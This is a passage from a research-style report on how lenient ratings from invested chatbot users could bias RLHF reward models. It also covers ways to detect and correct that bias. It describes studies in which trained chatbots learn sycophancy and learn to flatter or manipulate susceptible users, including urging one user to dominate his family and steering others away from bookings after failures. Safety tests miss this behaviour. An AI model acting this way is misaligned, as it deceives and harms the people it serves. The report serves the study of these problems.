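| Each user counts equally | 58% | +0.32 |
| Ratings as collected | 44% | −0.24 |

With the ratings as collected, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher, even though four-fifths of the users lean towards the correct one. This happens once invested users supply more than 43% of the comparisons, which in this example means they rate more than three times as often as everyone else.

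Collecting more ratings from the same people would not remove the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the general rule that if some condition shifts preferences by δ in a fraction f of the ratings, the pooled preference moves from p to p + fδ. In this example, that gives 0.65 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.44. Random mistakes in both directions tend to average out as data accumulate, but a shift in one direction stays, so a larger sample only makes the 44% estimate more precise. The paper is about paid raters whose work distresses them, and its numbers are illustrative too.

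The bias in this example is far larger than the quarter of a standard deviation that Izuma and Murayama estimated for the effect of choosing. If opinions follow a bell curve and investment shifts them by only that much, invested users would mark the failure as bad about 61% of the time, and the rate across all the data would be 64%. The correct answer would win 59% of the collected comparisons, so it would still get the higher reward. But if the two answers were closer, and other users preferred the correct one only 53% of the time, the same shift would lower its share to 47% and the wrong answer would get the higher reward.

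### Leniency and underreporting

A lenient rater does not necessarily distort a comparison. Suppose the subscriber adds one star to everything. If she gives the correct answer four stars instead of three, and the wrong answer three instead of two, the difference is still one star. In general, if user j rates an answer y at r(y) + b, where b is that user's leniency, then

[r(A) + b] − [r(B) + b] = r(A) − r(B),

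and the leniency cancels.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tested an adjustment for each person's usual score and how widely they spread their scores, using ratings that 1,394 people had given to chatbot answers. The adjustment reduced the error in predicting individual scores by 8.6%. But the accuracy of predicting which of two answers a person preferred stayed at 68.3%, because adding a constant or stretching a scale does not change the order of two answers.

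Underreporting failures does change the correct answer's lead. Suppose the subscriber adds a further amount c only when an answer contains a wrong deadline. The lead falls from r(A) − r(B) to r(A) − r(B) − c, and if c is larger than the original lead, she will prefer the wrong answer. Researchers who study grading face a similar problem. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a standard model that gives each rater one number for severity. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that such models usually assume a rater is equally severe with everyone they grade, which may be unrealistic if the rater is biased about particular people.

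Even constant leniency cancels out only when the same person rates both of the answers being compared. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually applies to a single answer, so a company has to compare ratings from different people. Suppose lenient users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the answers they rate and strict users to 50%, regardless of what the answers say. Both groups give the same number of ratings, but the chatbot flatters lenient users in 70% of its answers and strict users in 30%. Flattering answers will then get a thumbs-up 78% of the time and plain ones 62%. A reward model trained on these ratings could learn that people like flattery, even though nobody in this example does.

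Chatbots may well give long-term users more agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages that invited agreement with something the models should have challenged. Putting a matching profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Users also choose their own prompts, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that their unrecorded aims influence both those prompts and their feedback, so a reward model can fail to separate the effects of the two.

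Side-by-side comparisons avoid the problem of constant leniency, but they don't show which raters are biased. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between pairs alone can't identify the types of rater in the data. If 44% of choices favor the correct answer, the raters could be two groups that disagree or a single group that slightly prefers the wrong answer.

### From a small gap to a strong habit

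A gap of −0.24 is small, but training can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Companies usually let a model pursue high scores while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. Under ideal conditions, this multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

e^(β × reward gap),

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the model started out giving the correct and the wrong answer equally often, and never gave any other. The table shows how often it would give the correct answer after training.

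| Training pressure (β) | Each user counts equally | Ratings as collected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 44% |
| 4 | 78% | 28% |
| 10 | 96% | 8% |

With strong pressure, a modest disagreement among users becomes a nearly fixed habit.

Nobody appears to have trained a model on ratings from people known to be invested in a chatbot. The closest mathematical work concerns a general bias towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which a user signals a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. They show that when training pressure is weak, it makes agreement more common if

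average reward of agreeing responses > average reward of correcting responses.

The mean-gap condition compares the average scores of agreeing and other responses that the model would have given before this stage of training. When optimization pressure is strong, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can increase agreement even if agreeing responses score lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap back to the ratings. If the Bradley–Terry model describes people's preferences correctly, the sign of the gap depends on the average log-odds with which agreeing responses beat correcting ones, not on which side wins more often. Suppose agreement wins nine kinds of comparison by 55% to 45% and loses a tenth by 95% to 5%. The average log-odds are −0.11, so training reduces agreement, because the one strong rejection outweighs the nine mild preferences. If lenient users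 softened that rejection to 80% against 20%, the average would be +0.04 and training would increase agreement. Commitment bias could therefore do harm even if people still rejected bad answers, by making them reject those answers less strongly.

The effect is also larger when the model was uncertain before training. A model that agrees with a false belief half the time produces many agreeing responses for training to reinforce, while one that almost never agrees produces few. The subscriber's thumbs-up is therefore unlikely to change a model that reliably gives the correct tax deadline, but it could change one that sometimes answers 30 days and sometimes 60.

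To see how often the condition holds, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the right answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 correcting ones, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several responses and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

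Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common, and it changes the trained model less than any other way of doing that. In the tax example, it would take 0.24 off the wrong answer's score, so the two answers would score the same and the model would keep giving each half the time. The penalty would prevent the ratings from making the model worse, but would not teach it the right deadline. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement and someone who knows which beliefs are false. They derived the penalty but did not test it in training, although they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy.

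Shapira and colleagues' theory applies to any bias in ratings that favours agreement. It would cover commitment bias if that bias led users to rate agreement more highly, but they don't show that it does. They conjecture that users may be more biased than paid raters, because people who rate answers to their own prompts may share a mistaken belief in the prompt and so prefer the answer that repeats it. This bias would come from loyalty to one's own opinion, which a person can have before becoming invested in a chatbot.

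### How much flattery comes from ratings

Real preference data give the conjecture some support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of ratings to measure whether people preferred the more validating of two responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating response minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

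| Who gave the ratings | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Crowdworkers playing the part of users | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Annotators from five countries, recruited to study differences in values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Users of the public site rewarded validation of a bad moral claim much more than the other raters did. But the three collections contain different prompts and responses, so the difference may not come from the raters. Across all kinds of claims, the crowdworkers favoured validation slightly more than the site's users did. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact. Chatbot Arena's standard comparisons hide the models' names until people have voted, so loyalty to one chatbot probably doesn't explain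 the 23.4 points.

There is also evidence that ratings are not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training, using three measures. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and examples of good responses, they were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it.

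This weakens any argument that a flattering model must have learned to flatter from its users. It doesn't show that users' ratings are harmless, because the study did not vary who gave the preferences or how much weight they carried. A company can also give user ratings more weight than these recipes gave to preferences, as OpenAI may have done in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy, but commitment bias might instead let a plain factual error that flatters nobody go uncorrected.

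### Wrong labels and an accurate-looking reward model

A company might not notice if its ratings had gone badly wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found evidence for this in the behaviour of both raters and reward models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. They did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

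One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page showed a different response, which claimed that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". In such cases, people defended a response because they believed they had picked it, which resembles commitment bias on a small scale.

However, only 21% of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped response. Another 35% matched the response the person had actually chosen, and 36% were too vague to attribute to either. Many people may have read carelessly or not wanted to object. They also did not rate the swapped response, so the study can't show whether believing they had chosen it raised their opinion of it.

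Wu then trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected labels in some of them. In a small model, swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of good and bad responses. In a larger model, it took 33%. The small model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

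Wu used the weakened scores to choose the best of up to 64 responses. With half the labels swapped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But the reward model trained with the swapped labels gave its choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so anyone relying on it would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

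These errors were random, whereas commitment bias would push ratings in one direction. In the tax example, bias lowers the correct answer's share from 65% to 44%, in effect by changing 21% of the labels. If the same number of labels were wrong at random, the correct answer's share would still be about 59%. Random errors narrow the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers, but they don't reverse the ranking until half the labels are wrong. Wu's 16% and 33% are therefore not safe limits for a biased group of users.

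Wu's results may also understate how hard a biased reward model could be to detect. The test comparisons kept their original labels, so the bias could have lowered accuracy. If a company instead tested its reward model on more ratings from the same invested users, the test would contain the same bias, and a model that had learned to favour the 60-day answer would score higher because of it.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Swapping the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the closest responses nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the clearest difference left it largely intact. Close comparisons are also where a commitment bias of realistic size would change people's choices.

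### A model that learns whom to flatter

The reward gap of −0.24 in the tax example applies only if the model treats everyone alike. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could learn to treat people differently. The gap is −0.85 for invested users alone and +0.62 for other users. A model that could tell the two groups apart would earn the most reward by flattering invested users and telling the others the truth. The invested users' share of all ratings would then matter much less, because other users' preferences would no longer offset theirs.

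Williams and colleagues produced this kind of targeting with simulated users. They trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. In a therapy-like setting, some users approved when the chatbot encouraged their harmful wishes and others did not. The chatbot could see a short description of each user's character.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. In one pair of conversations, a chef, Mateo, admitted shouting at his assistant and snapping at his wife. When he was described as independent-minded, the chatbot praised him for recognising the harm and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When he was described as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

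The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. In three versions, they gave it general instructions, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. In a fourth, they used the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In two of the settings, the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from borderline conversations that had not been vetoed.

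Sometimes the veto led to subtler manipulation. The chatbot that had lied about failed bookings learned to talk people out of booking instead. It told one user who wanted a film festival pass that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring, and suggested trying a shorter film first.

Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Those tests also failed to detect most of the original problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored about the same for sycophancy and toxicity after training as before.

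These users were susceptible because the researchers described them that way, and they had no history with the chatbot that could have made them loyal. The experiment is therefore evidence of how a minority's biased ratings can change a trained model, not of how invested people rate. A real subscriber's bias would probably be much milder than approval of a chatbot that tells someone to dominate his family. The responses it favors could also be harder for an outside model to veto. Such a model can identify the advice to Mateo as harmful, but it needs information about the tax rules to detect anything wrong with a 60-day deadline. A chatbot could also target invested users only if their investment showed in their messages or in its memory of them.

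### What training on real reactions changed

Of the researchers behind these studies, only Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model on real users' reactions and then released it to others. Their study therefore shows which habits a model picks up from ordinary clicks. Besides the version that gave hearts a weight of 0.3, they tested a milder one with a weight of 0.1.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
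|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from the reward model trained on experts' judgments, so the version that users rewarded most scored lowest by the experts' standards. Its tone was more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

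Users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on hearts therefore taught the chatbot to say goodbye too early. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a person typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. These changes didn't require any user to want them, because the reward model only had to learn what tended to accompany a heart. It could learn from habits that come with long use or affection in the same way.

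Han and colleagues did not measure how long people had used Meta AI, how attached they were to it or how often each person clicked, so invested users may have given many of the hearts, especially in conversations about companionship, or very few. The results would look the same if newcomers simply enjoyed a cheerful chatbot. The researchers also found that the reward model sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. People's dislike of being refused is enough to explain that finding.

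Another Meta project, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), trains models on what users write next instead of whether they click. It also uses each person's long-term conversation history, and its models did better than strong alternatives when results were measured user by user. Training on replies could catch some of the failures that clicks miss. For example, an experienced user who types "check that again" tells the company that something was wrong, even without clicking thumbs-down. But a subscriber who believes the 60-day deadline, or has already excused it, would not write such a reply.

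## How to detect the bias in feedback data

To find out whether invested users overlook failures, a company has to rule out other explanations for the subscriber's thumbs-up. She may have missed the error, noticed it and let it pass, got more out of the chatbot than other people do, stayed after stricter users quit, or enjoyed being flattered. Five kinds of test can help, though some rule out many more explanations than others. No company appears to have published a test that compares invested users with other users, but researchers have used most of the methods for other purposes.

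### Answers with known errors

The strongest test is to have invested and uninvested users rate the same answers, when the researchers know which answers contain errors. Real benefit can't explain a difference in the ratings, because an error such as the 60-day deadline is as wrong for a subscriber as for a newcomer. Extra flattery can't explain it either, because both groups read the same words. Selection still could, since people who choose to invest may already differ from those who don't. To rule that out, researchers would have to assign investment at random, as in the missing experiment.

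*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) shows how to plant realistic errors. The researchers took ten statements that a chatbot might make about website data and put common AI mistakes into four of them. One statement gave the share of visitors aged 45 to 70 who arrived through email, but its calculation left out the step that selects that age group. Participants judged how accurate the statements were. Of the 90 people who described their chatbot use, 79 used chatbots daily or often, so the study had few light users for comparison.

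The test also needs to include correct answers, because someone who clicks thumbs-down on everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that a test that counts only caught errors rewards suspicion, and it recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones.

A comparison group matters because people with no stake in a chatbot also give accurate ones lower ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 recruits to one of four versions of a chatbot. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% on a factual test in which a user kept pushing wrong answers, while the ordinary version scored 59.6%. Yet the recruits found the more accurate version less respectful and less satisfying. A company that tested only its subscribers might see the same dislike and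 wrongly attribute it to their loyalty.

### Seeing fewer errors or reporting fewer

Suppose uninvested users click thumbs-down on 70% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones, while invested users do so on 40% and 3%. The invested users report fewer errors, but they also make fewer false complaints. They could be worse at telling good answers from bad, or less willing to complain. Psychologists have used signal detection theory to separate these possibilities since the 1960s.

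The theory assumes that every answer leaves the user with some amount of doubt. Bad answers cause more doubt on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the user clicks thumbs-down when the doubt passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average doubt that bad answers cause and the average that good ones cause, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, a positive criterion is conservative, which here means a reluctance to complain. The formulas are

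d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of bad answers that users flag and F is the share of good ones. The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| Users | z(H) | z(F) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvested (70% and 10%) | 0.52 | −1.28 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Invested (40% and 3%) | −0.25 | −1.88 | 1.63 | 1.07 |

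The invested users notice errors nearly as well as the others, but they need much more doubt before they flag an answer. If they kept their own sensitivity and used the other group's threshold, they would flag 67% of the bad answers. Their lower sensitivity therefore explains only about 3 points of the 30-point gap, and their higher threshold explains nearly all the rest.

That reluctance may have a cause other than commitment bias. A user who dislikes rating buttons, for example, would have a high criterion for any chatbot. Researchers should therefore calculate the criterion separately for the user's own chatbot and for another one.

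Sensitivity can mislead too, because the theory assumes that users always click once their doubt passes the threshold. Suppose invested users notice exactly what other users notice but click only four out of every seven times their doubt passes the threshold. They would flag 40% of the bad answers and 5.7% of the good ones. Their measured sensitivity would be 1.33, so they would seem worse at telling bad answers from good ones when they were only clicking less often.

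The estimates also need a lot of data. If the invested users had flagged 5% of the good answers instead of 3%, their sensitivity would have been 1.39 instead of 1.63. For a single user, a share of 0% or 100% makes z infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flagged answers and 1 to the total number of answers. Someone who flags none of ten good answers then gets a rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

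Researchers recently used the method to rule out a similar confusion. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes training in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, a mix that could have taught them to call everything AI-generated. Their sensitivity rose by 0.36, while their criterion shifted by a statistically insignificant 0.12, so they had mostly become better at telling the images apart.

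### Anchoring vignettes

Star ratings are also hard to compare because two people can mean different things by four stars. In 2004, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people or situations that respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. In their best-known example, people in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did. But many of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an invented person who had almost none, and after the researchers adjusted for the vignette ratings, the Mexican respondents came out as having more say.

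For chatbots, the vignettes could be three prepared answers about the tax appeal. One gives the wrong deadline, one is correct but vague, and one is correct and complete. Suppose the subscriber and the new user also rate the same fourth answer from their chatbot.

| Rater | Wrong answer | Vague answer | Complete answer | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| New user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

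The subscriber and the new user both give the chatbot four stars. But the subscriber ranks its answer equal to the vague answer in the vignettes, while the new user ranks it higher. Relative to the vignettes, the subscriber has the lower opinion of the chatbot, so her generous-looking ratings come from how she uses the scale.

The method works only if people apply the same standard to the vignettes as to their own case. Commitment bias would violate this assumption, because a committed user rates her own chatbot more leniently than others. The prepared answers should therefore carry no chatbot's name, or the name of one the subscriber doesn't know. If they carried the name of her own chatbot, her bias could raise all four ratings together, and the comparison would not reveal it.

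Raters must also be able to tell the prepared answers apart. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) similarly used answers known to be correct or wrong to check AI models that grade other models. The graders scored the correct answers 1.59 points higher than the wrong ones on a five-point scale, a gap that grew to 3.30 when they could see the right answer. People who don't know the tax rules may rate the wrong deadline as highly as the right one, which would make the wrong answer useless as an anchor.

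### The same answer under another name

Researchers can also show people the same answer under different chatbots' names, or under none. If subscribers forgive the 60-day deadline only when the answer carries their own chatbot's name, neither the answer's quality nor flattery in its text can be the reason. General tolerance of errors can't explain the difference either, since it should apply under any name, but the test can't rule out that the people who stayed are those who always liked this chatbot best.

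A model's name affects how people rate it, even when they have no history with a chatbot. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with one of six models. A page introduced the model under its real name or the name of a better or worse related model, so a person using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Before the tasks, people who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. The gap was smaller after the tasks but did not disappear. The quality of the finished work depended on the real model, and the name had no detectable effect on it.

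Expectation alone can therefore produce a name effect, which a company would have to subtract. If seeing the chatbot's own name reduces reports of an error by 4 percentage points among newcomers and by 12 among subscribers, investment accounts for at most 8 points. Some of those 8 points could also reflect trust that the chatbot has earned. The names influenced frequent chatbot users about as much as other people, but Morabito and colleagues asked only about people's use of chatbots in general, not their history with the model named.

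Repeating a rating test with the chatbots' names hidden shows whether loyalty raises ratings of a person's own chatbot or lowers ratings of its rivals. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) labeled its models "Model A" to "Model D" and shuffled the order of their answers, so reputation and position could not explain people's preferences.

Companies that use AI to grade answers should hide the name of the model that wrote each answer from the AI grader too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), AI models judged texts with no labels, true labels and false labels. One score for Claude's writing fell from 60% when it was labeled as Claude's to about 18% when it was labeled as Gemini's.

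Loyal users may recognise their chatbot by its style even when its name is hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), AI graders favoured their own medical answers even without names, and showing the names changed the size of this preference by only about 8%. To keep users from recognising the style, researchers could have a different model rewrite all the test answers in neutral language. Labels naming the chatbot would then be believable whether they were true or false.

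### Outsiders who rate the same conversations

Researchers can ask outsiders to rate subscribers' conversations, which requires no planted errors or false names. If subscribers get better answers because they write better prompts, outsiders should see that the answers are better too. This test can rule out better answers as the reason for subscribers' higher ratings, at least where the improvement would show in the text. It can't rule out selection or flattery, since a compliment may please the subscriber but not an outsider.

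Outsiders and users disagree a lot even when nobody is invested. In *Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024), outsiders rated 1,920 conversations in which paid workers had acted out emotional situations with four chatbots. The outsiders' ratings correlated with the workers' at only 0.32. The outsiders also barely agreed with each other, and their ratings blurred differences between the chatbots that had been clear to the workers.

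Better agreement among the outsiders does not solve the problem. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), three outsiders rated conversations between users and an assistant that guided them through practical tasks. The outsiders' ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but at only 0.24 with the users' ratings. *GAUGE* (2026) found that a panel's satisfaction ratings for 150 conversations had no significant association with whether the AI had completed the task. The outsiders should therefore have the correct answers in front of them, or they may also approve wrong answers such as the 60-day deadline.

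Some gap between users' and outsiders' ratings is normal, so the useful figure is how much larger the gap is among invested users. Suppose subscribers rate their own conversations 4.5 stars on average and outsiders rate the same conversations 3.5, while newcomers rate theirs 4.0 and outsiders rate those 3.6. The gaps are 1.0 and 0.4 stars, so 0.6 stars remain to be explained by investment, selection and flattery.

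### One user over time

A company can deal with departures by comparing each person with their own earlier ratings. A simple model of user i's rating in month t is

rating(i, t) = a(i) + m(t) + β × investment(i, t) + error.

Here a(i) is the person's usual generosity, m(t) covers changes that affect everyone, such as a new model, and β is the change in rating that goes with each unit of added investment. A person who has always been lenient has a high a(i), which does not affect β. The company should keep the ratings of people who later quit, because dropping them would reintroduce selection bias.

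β still mixes commitment bias with anything else that grows alongside investment. In two years, the subscriber may have learned to write better prompts, and the chatbot may have learned from its memory of her what she likes to hear. Giving the same people fresh sets of equally difficult planted errors, perhaps in their first month and their twelfth, would remove both problems.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is a good model for such a study because participants rated the chatbot after every conversation. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to the chatbot once and returned a month later, which helps distinguish the effects of repeated use from those of passing time. Among the daily users, sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points out of 100 per week, mostly because of the last week, when they were about to lose access. Their ratings of helpfulness did not rise.

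How people rate an unfamiliar chatbot against their own can depend on how long they have used the new one. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people who already had an AI companion spent several weeks with an unfamiliar chatbot. At first they carried over their feelings about their companion to the new chatbot. In the second week, the difference between their ratings of the two grew significantly on 16 of 22 measures. A researcher who compared the two only on the first day would have underestimated how differently people felt about them.

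### Ratings and behaviour

The weakest test compares users' ratings with their behaviour. If the subscriber clicks thumbs-up and then types "check that again", she has probably noticed a problem and not reported it. A retry is harder to interpret, because she may only have wanted a second version to choose from. Behaviour can help to separate errors that users miss from errors they notice but don't report, but it doesn't rule out any of the other explanations.

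In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude to look for failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude found them in about 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Many users just left, which looks the same in a log whether they gave up or got what they needed.

Deployed tools show how loosely ratings and behaviour fit together:

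- For an AI programming assistant, *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.117 between users' ratings and whether they uploaded the resulting code to a shared project. That is about 1% of the variation. More talkative or engaged users also tended to leave more ratings.
- Users of a scientific research tool rated fewer than 2% of its reports but clicked links in at least 15% of one kind, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). The link clicks were the better guide to who would come back.
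- In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), the mood of programmers' messages had a correlation of 0.15 with whether they were still using the tool some weeks later.

Users' clicks and actions are only weakly linked, so a mismatch between them for one user means little, but a company could still compare groups. If subscribers ask for corrections after 12% of their thumbs-up clicks and newcomers after 5%, subscribers may be excusing errors they have noticed, or they may just be more used to asking for corrections.

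### Measuring investment

All five tests need a way to tell who is invested. Companies already record tenure, hours of use and spending, but each of these reflects other things too. Anthropic found that AI research and managing code were among the tasks whose users had the longest tenure, while writing haikus and checking sports scores were among those whose users had the shortest. Old and new accounts could therefore give different ratings because their users do different tasks. Spending also depends on income and on whether an employer is paying.

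Heavy use is a poor proxy for commitment because it also goes with skill and real benefit. Suppose light users get a bad answer 15% of the time and heavy users, who write better prompts, get one 10% of the time. If both groups report half of their bad answers, light users will complain about 7.5% of answers and heavy users about 5%. Heavy users would then complain a third less often, even though they are equally strict.

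Users' skill can also shift the figures in the opposite direction. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had Claude grade how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations. Failures appeared in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users', partly because skilled users attempted harder tasks. But the least skilled users showed no reaction to 85.6% of the failures in their conversations, compared with 22.1% for the most skilled. Part of this difference arises because pushing back on an answer counted as a sign of skill. Still, if heavy users tend to be skilled, their readiness to object could hide a commitment bias.

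Custom personas and saved instructions are a more direct record of effort, though they may also improve the answers. Expressed attachment is closer to what researchers want to measure, but it is hard to infer from text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported in their own posts with the judgments of human and AI readers. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

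People can misjudge their own AI use when asked about it directly. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 52 people donated chat histories containing 140,000 messages. They underestimated how often they had asked AI to make personal judgments and decisions for them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that almost nobody expected to use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did when they had the chance. The survey in *Safety Nudges* (2026) reduces the guesswork by asking people to look through their chat history before estimating how many messages they send a day. People are probably better at reporting things chat logs don't record, such as whether they have recommended the chatbot to colleagues or would miss it.

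If a study added these measures into one number, a lonely user on a free account and an indifferent user with an expensive subscription could score the same.

### Consent and privacy

A company that plants errors to see who complains should do so in a separate rating task rather than in real conversations. The task should use questions the participants haven't asked for themselves and show the right answers as soon as they finish. If the company put a false tax deadline into a real conversation, someone could miss an appeal because of it, and a correction the next day might come too late.

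An opt-in panel is the safer form. Members would agree in advance that some answers over the coming months will contain mistakes, without learning which ones. But people who expect errors look harder for them, so if investment mainly makes users less watchful, a panel might hide the effect that the researchers are looking for. Making the errors rare and the study long would help.

False names involve deception too. Morabito and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and explained the false descriptions to participants at the end. The risk is greater for attached users, who could be distressed to hear that their companion had changed, even if they believed it only for an afternoon. Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout the trial, and a study of attached users would need at least that much monitoring.

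Instead of planting errors, a company can check a random sample of past answers and see which users reported the chatbot's real errors. This deceives nobody, but the comparison is weaker because different users will have met different errors. If the check turns up the wrong deadline in the subscriber's conversation while she still has time to appeal, the company ought to tell her.

Some of these tests are harder to run when a company separates feedback from the user's account, as Anthropic and Google do. Before discarding the user's identity, a company could label each click with a broad category, such as "under six months" or "over six months". It could then compare the groups on known errors, but following one person for a year would require a lasting code for that person, and therefore their consent.

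Attachment is the most intrusive thing to measure, because the evidence for it is in conversations about loneliness, illness and love. To protect privacy, software could grade the conversations and give researchers only a level of attachment, and researchers could publish results only for large groups. The donation tool that Cheng, Lam and colleagues built rewards donors with a report on how they use AI. But the most attached users, whom researchers most need to study, may be the least willing to share their conversations, so even a careful panel could miss them.

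## How to correct for the bias, and the case against correcting

In the tax example, invested users are a fifth of all users but give 60% of the ratings. Their leniency lowers the rate of bad marks on the wrong deadline from 70% to 46%. If tests show that commitment bias causes this leniency, the company has to decide what to do with the ratings.

### Counting each user equally

The simplest correction weights each group by its share of users. Invested users are 20% of users but supply 60% of the ratings, so each of their ratings counts as one third of a rating (20/60). Each rating from the other users counts as two (80/40). This weighting raises the rate of bad marks from 46% to 62%.

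The reweighted figure doesn't reach 70% because reweighting corrects only the mix of users. The remaining 8 points come from how invested users judge, and the company could remove them by weighting alone only if it ignored those users altogether.

Uneven weights also make an estimate less precise, because fewer ratings do most of the work. Kish's formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives the number of equally weighted ratings that would be as informative:

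effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For 1,000 ratings, the weights add up to 600 × 1/3 + 400 × 2 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 600 × 1/9 + 400 × 4, or about 1,667. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,667 = 600, so the company loses the equivalent of 40% of its data.

The lost precision matters more if the bias is small. With a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the choice effect, 64% of the failures in the data would have bad marks, and reweighting would raise that to 68%. If the company had fewer than about 50 ratings of this failure, the lost precision would do more harm on average than the remaining bias.

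Weighting can correct only for the differences it takes into account. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows this in a study of whether AI models' written reasoning matches how they reach their answers. The researchers took only the problems the models had solved and weighted them by number of steps to resemble the full set. They checked the result against the actual figure for the full set and found that the weighting had removed only 23% of the error.

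Giving every user equal weight is also a choice about fairness. Invested users may account for 60% of conversations as well as 60% of ratings. A company that cares about the average conversation rather than the average user would then have a reason not to reweight the ratings.

### Estimating each person's errors

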